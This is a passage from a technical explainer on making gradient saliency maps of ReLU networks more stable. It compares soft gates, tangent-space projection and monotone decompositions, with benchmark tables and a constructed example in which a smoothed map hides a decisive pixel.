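The ordinary backward pass multiplies the signal at each ReLU by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace this hard gate with

Φ(zⱼ/τ)

where Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 along the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With their setting of τ = 0.6, the gate is 0.16 at z = −0.6, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.84 at z = 0.6. The forward pass keeps its hard ReLUs, so the predictions do not change. The maps, originally "excitation pullbacks", now go by the name "semantic pullbacks".

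For the network x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), the gradient jumps from (1, 0) at (1.001, 1) to (0, 1) at (1, 1.001). With soft gates, the explanation changes only from about (0.501, 0.499) to (0.499, 0.501).

The justification is that this averages the gradient over similar inputs. If a neuron's pre-activation varies around z with standard deviation τ across those inputs, the neuron is on for a fraction Φ(z/τ) of them. Multiplying these fractions along a path through the network gives the average gradient only if the neurons switch independently, which Satkiewicz and colleagues assume.

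The soft map is the gradient of a smoothed network when there is one hidden layer, but with more layers it is generally not the gradient of any function, so there is no surrogate that it describes exactly. In a gradient, the score of x₁ must change with x₂ at the same rate as the score of x₂ changes with x₁, and soft gates in several layers generally break this symmetry.

They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images. Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts the change in the output when noise replaces patches of the image. The mosaic test measures how much of the attribution falls on pictures of the right class. The results for a ResNet50 were:

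| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Relative change under slight noise (lower is better) | Mosaic test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 83.3 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft gates | 6.0 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

In 60 comparisons across three architectures, using the new backward pass improved a gradient method in 46, worsened it in 7 and made no clear difference in 7. One of the architectures was a transformer without hard ReLU gates. There, the new backward pass keeps the gate values but leaves out how they change with the input, so its gains on that network have nothing to do with breakpoints.

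The infidelity result shows that soft gates predict large changes better, which a gradient is not meant to do, but it does not show that they measure the slope better. Raising τ from 0.6 to 1 made the maps of both convolutional networks more stable but lowered their scores on two other tests of faithfulness.

Soft gates favour paths through strongly active neurons. As a deeper explanation for the results, Satkiewicz and colleagues hypothesise, but have not tested, that most of these paths become fixed early in training, after which the network learns approximately like a kernel model.

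Humayun and colleagues saw boundaries near the data keep moving late in training. That does not refute the hypothesis, because neurons far from their switching points could stay on throughout. Recording which neurons stay strongly active for the same images during training would test it directly. Soft gates can be useful even if the hypothesis is false, but it would then be harder to argue that their maps show how the network organises its computation.

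A variant adds the map to the image and recomputes the map several times, then uses the total change to the image as the explanation. When the target class was ostrich, this added ostrich-like necks and beaks to pictures without ostriches. The result shows which features the network associates with ostriches, but not what it detected in the original picture.

### Projection onto the tangent space

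Another option is to compute the ordinary gradient and discard the part that points off the data manifold. For example, suppose the function is 51x₁ − 49x₂ and the two features are always equal in the data. Projecting the gradient (51, −49) onto the line x₁ = x₂ gives (1, 1).

The projected map correctly predicts the change in output when both features change together, as they do in the data. But raising x₁ alone by 0.1 raises the output by 5.1, while the projected map predicts a rise of 0.1. Projection therefore hides the off-manifold sensitivity that adversarial examples can exploit.

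Nor does projection remove the effect of breakpoints, because it keeps the part of each gradient jump that lies in the tangent space.

The tangent space of photographs can only be estimated, unlike that of the digits Bordt and colleagues generated. If the estimate has too few dimensions, the projection also discards real variation, but the map usually still looks clean.

### Two monotone parts

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network f into two networks, g and h, with f = g − h. Neither has negative weights, so raising an input can never lower their outputs. Both are also convex, so their slope never falls along a line. The split applies this identity layer by layer:

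max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b

For the tent network, up to constants, g is max(0, x) + max(0, x − 2) and h is 2·max(0, x − 1).

| Input | Slope of the tent | Slope of g | Slope of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < x < 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 < x < 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| x > 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The breakpoints remain, but the split reveals influences that cancel in the plain gradient. Above x = 2, the plain gradient map is blank because increasing x raises the output through g and lowers it equally through h.

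In deep networks, the numbers in g and h grow very large because no terms cancel. Zimmermann and Loho therefore subtract α times the product of the absolute weights from the gradients. For a single weight w in the last layer, the gradient of g becomes (1 − α)·w if w is positive and α·w if it is negative. With α = 0.5, both are half the original gradient. With α = 0.4, positive weights count 1.5 times as much as negative ones, and with α = 0, negative weights don't count.

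The next table shows the effect on one of their methods for a VGG16, a convolutional network. The middle column gives the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lay on the object.

| α | Highest score on the object | Relative change under slight noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.898 | 0.616 |
| 0.4 | 0.947 | 0.440 |
| 0.35 | 0.956 | 0.238 |
| 0 | 0.401 | 0.028 |

The maps at α = 0, which are closest to the true gradient of the split, were by far the most stable, but they found the object less often than a random map, which scored 0.458. The best maps came from an intermediate α, so they show neither the gradient of the network nor that of its parts.

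Finding the object is also different from finding the pixels that matter to the network. In the main comparison, the map that best located the object (scoring 0.938) did no better than a random map on a second test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the class score falls. It scored 1.590 and the random map 1.585, while LayerCAM, a related method that uses the original network, scored 2.474. The random map's score may be high because scattered grey pixels disrupt an image more than one grey patch does.

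### Comparing the costs

Of these remedies, only retraining can give a cleaner map that is still the exact gradient of the network making the predictions.

| Remedy | What the map describes | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-region training | The retrained network | Up to 1 point lower on MNIST | About 2.3 times as long per training step |
| Low-curvature training | The retrained network | Limited to that of a linear classifier as β nears 0 | A constant to subtract at each activation |
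| Adversarial training | The retrained network | Falls if the training is too strong | Several extra passes per training step |
| Integrated Gradients from the nearest decision boundary | The original network between that boundary and the image | Unchanged | A search for adversarial examples per image |
| Soft gates | In deep networks, generally no exact function | Unchanged | About one backward pass |
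| Tangent-space projection | The original network's response to realistic changes | Unchanged | A model of the data manifold |
| Monotone parts with shifted gradients | Neither the network nor its parts exactly | Unchanged | Two sets of activations in 64-bit arithmetic |

Using soft gates is the easiest way to get a steadier saliency map from an existing network, but the resulting scores are hard to interpret. Projection takes more work, but its scores have a clear meaning if the manifold estimate is good.

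### A cleaner map that hides a decisive pixel

A small constructed example shows what a user can lose. An image has 100 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Let m be the average brightness of 99 of them and p the brightness of the last one. A network computes

f = m + 25·max(0, 4p − 1.96) − 50·max(0, 4p − 2) + 25·max(0, 4p − 2.04)

and predicts "cat" if f is above 1. The three neurons form a narrow tent of height 1 around p = 0.5, so they affect the output only if p lies between 0.49 and 0.51.

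Suppose m = 0.4 and p = 127/255, or about 0.498. The tent contributes 0.80, so f is 1.20 and the prediction is "cat". If p falls by one brightness step, f falls to 0.81 and the prediction changes.

| Map | Score of the decisive pixel | Score of each other pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 100 | 0.010 |
| SmoothGrad with σ = 0.15 and unlimited copies | 0.0023 | 0.010 |
| Soft gates with τ = 0.6 | 0.0023 | 0.010 |

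The plain map is black except for one bright dot, which a user could easily mistake for noise. The other two maps are almost uniform and give the decisive pixel the lowest score in the image. The soft gates of the three neurons are nearly equal, at 0.52, 0.49 and 0.47, so their slopes of 100, −200 and 100 almost cancel. SmoothGrad gives the same result because noise of 0.15 in p changes the pre-activations by 0.6. With only 50 copies, SmoothGrad would usually still show a speck, but its sign would be random.

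The soft-gate score also depends on which weights the network uses to compute the function. If the neurons multiply p by 100 instead of 4 and the other weights change to compensate, f stays the same for every image, but the pixel's score rises from 0.0023 to 19.

The scores after projection depend on the data. If the pixel always has the same brightness as its eight neighbours, projection gives all nine pixels a score of 11, so the map highlights a patch instead of a single pixel. If the pixel never varies in the data, its score is zero.

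Integrated Gradients would identify the pixel if the baseline were on the nearest decision boundary, at about p = 0.496. The change in f from that baseline to the image is 0.20, and the method would attribute nearly all of it to this pixel.

Training for wide regions or against adversarial examples would make the network less likely to learn the tent, because the tent's nearest breakpoint is only half a brightness step from the image. If the pixel were part of a watermark that happened to appear on cat pictures, the retrained network would probably be better, and its clean map would be accurate. But someone explaining why the old network labelled this image a cat would still need the old network's map, with the bright dot.
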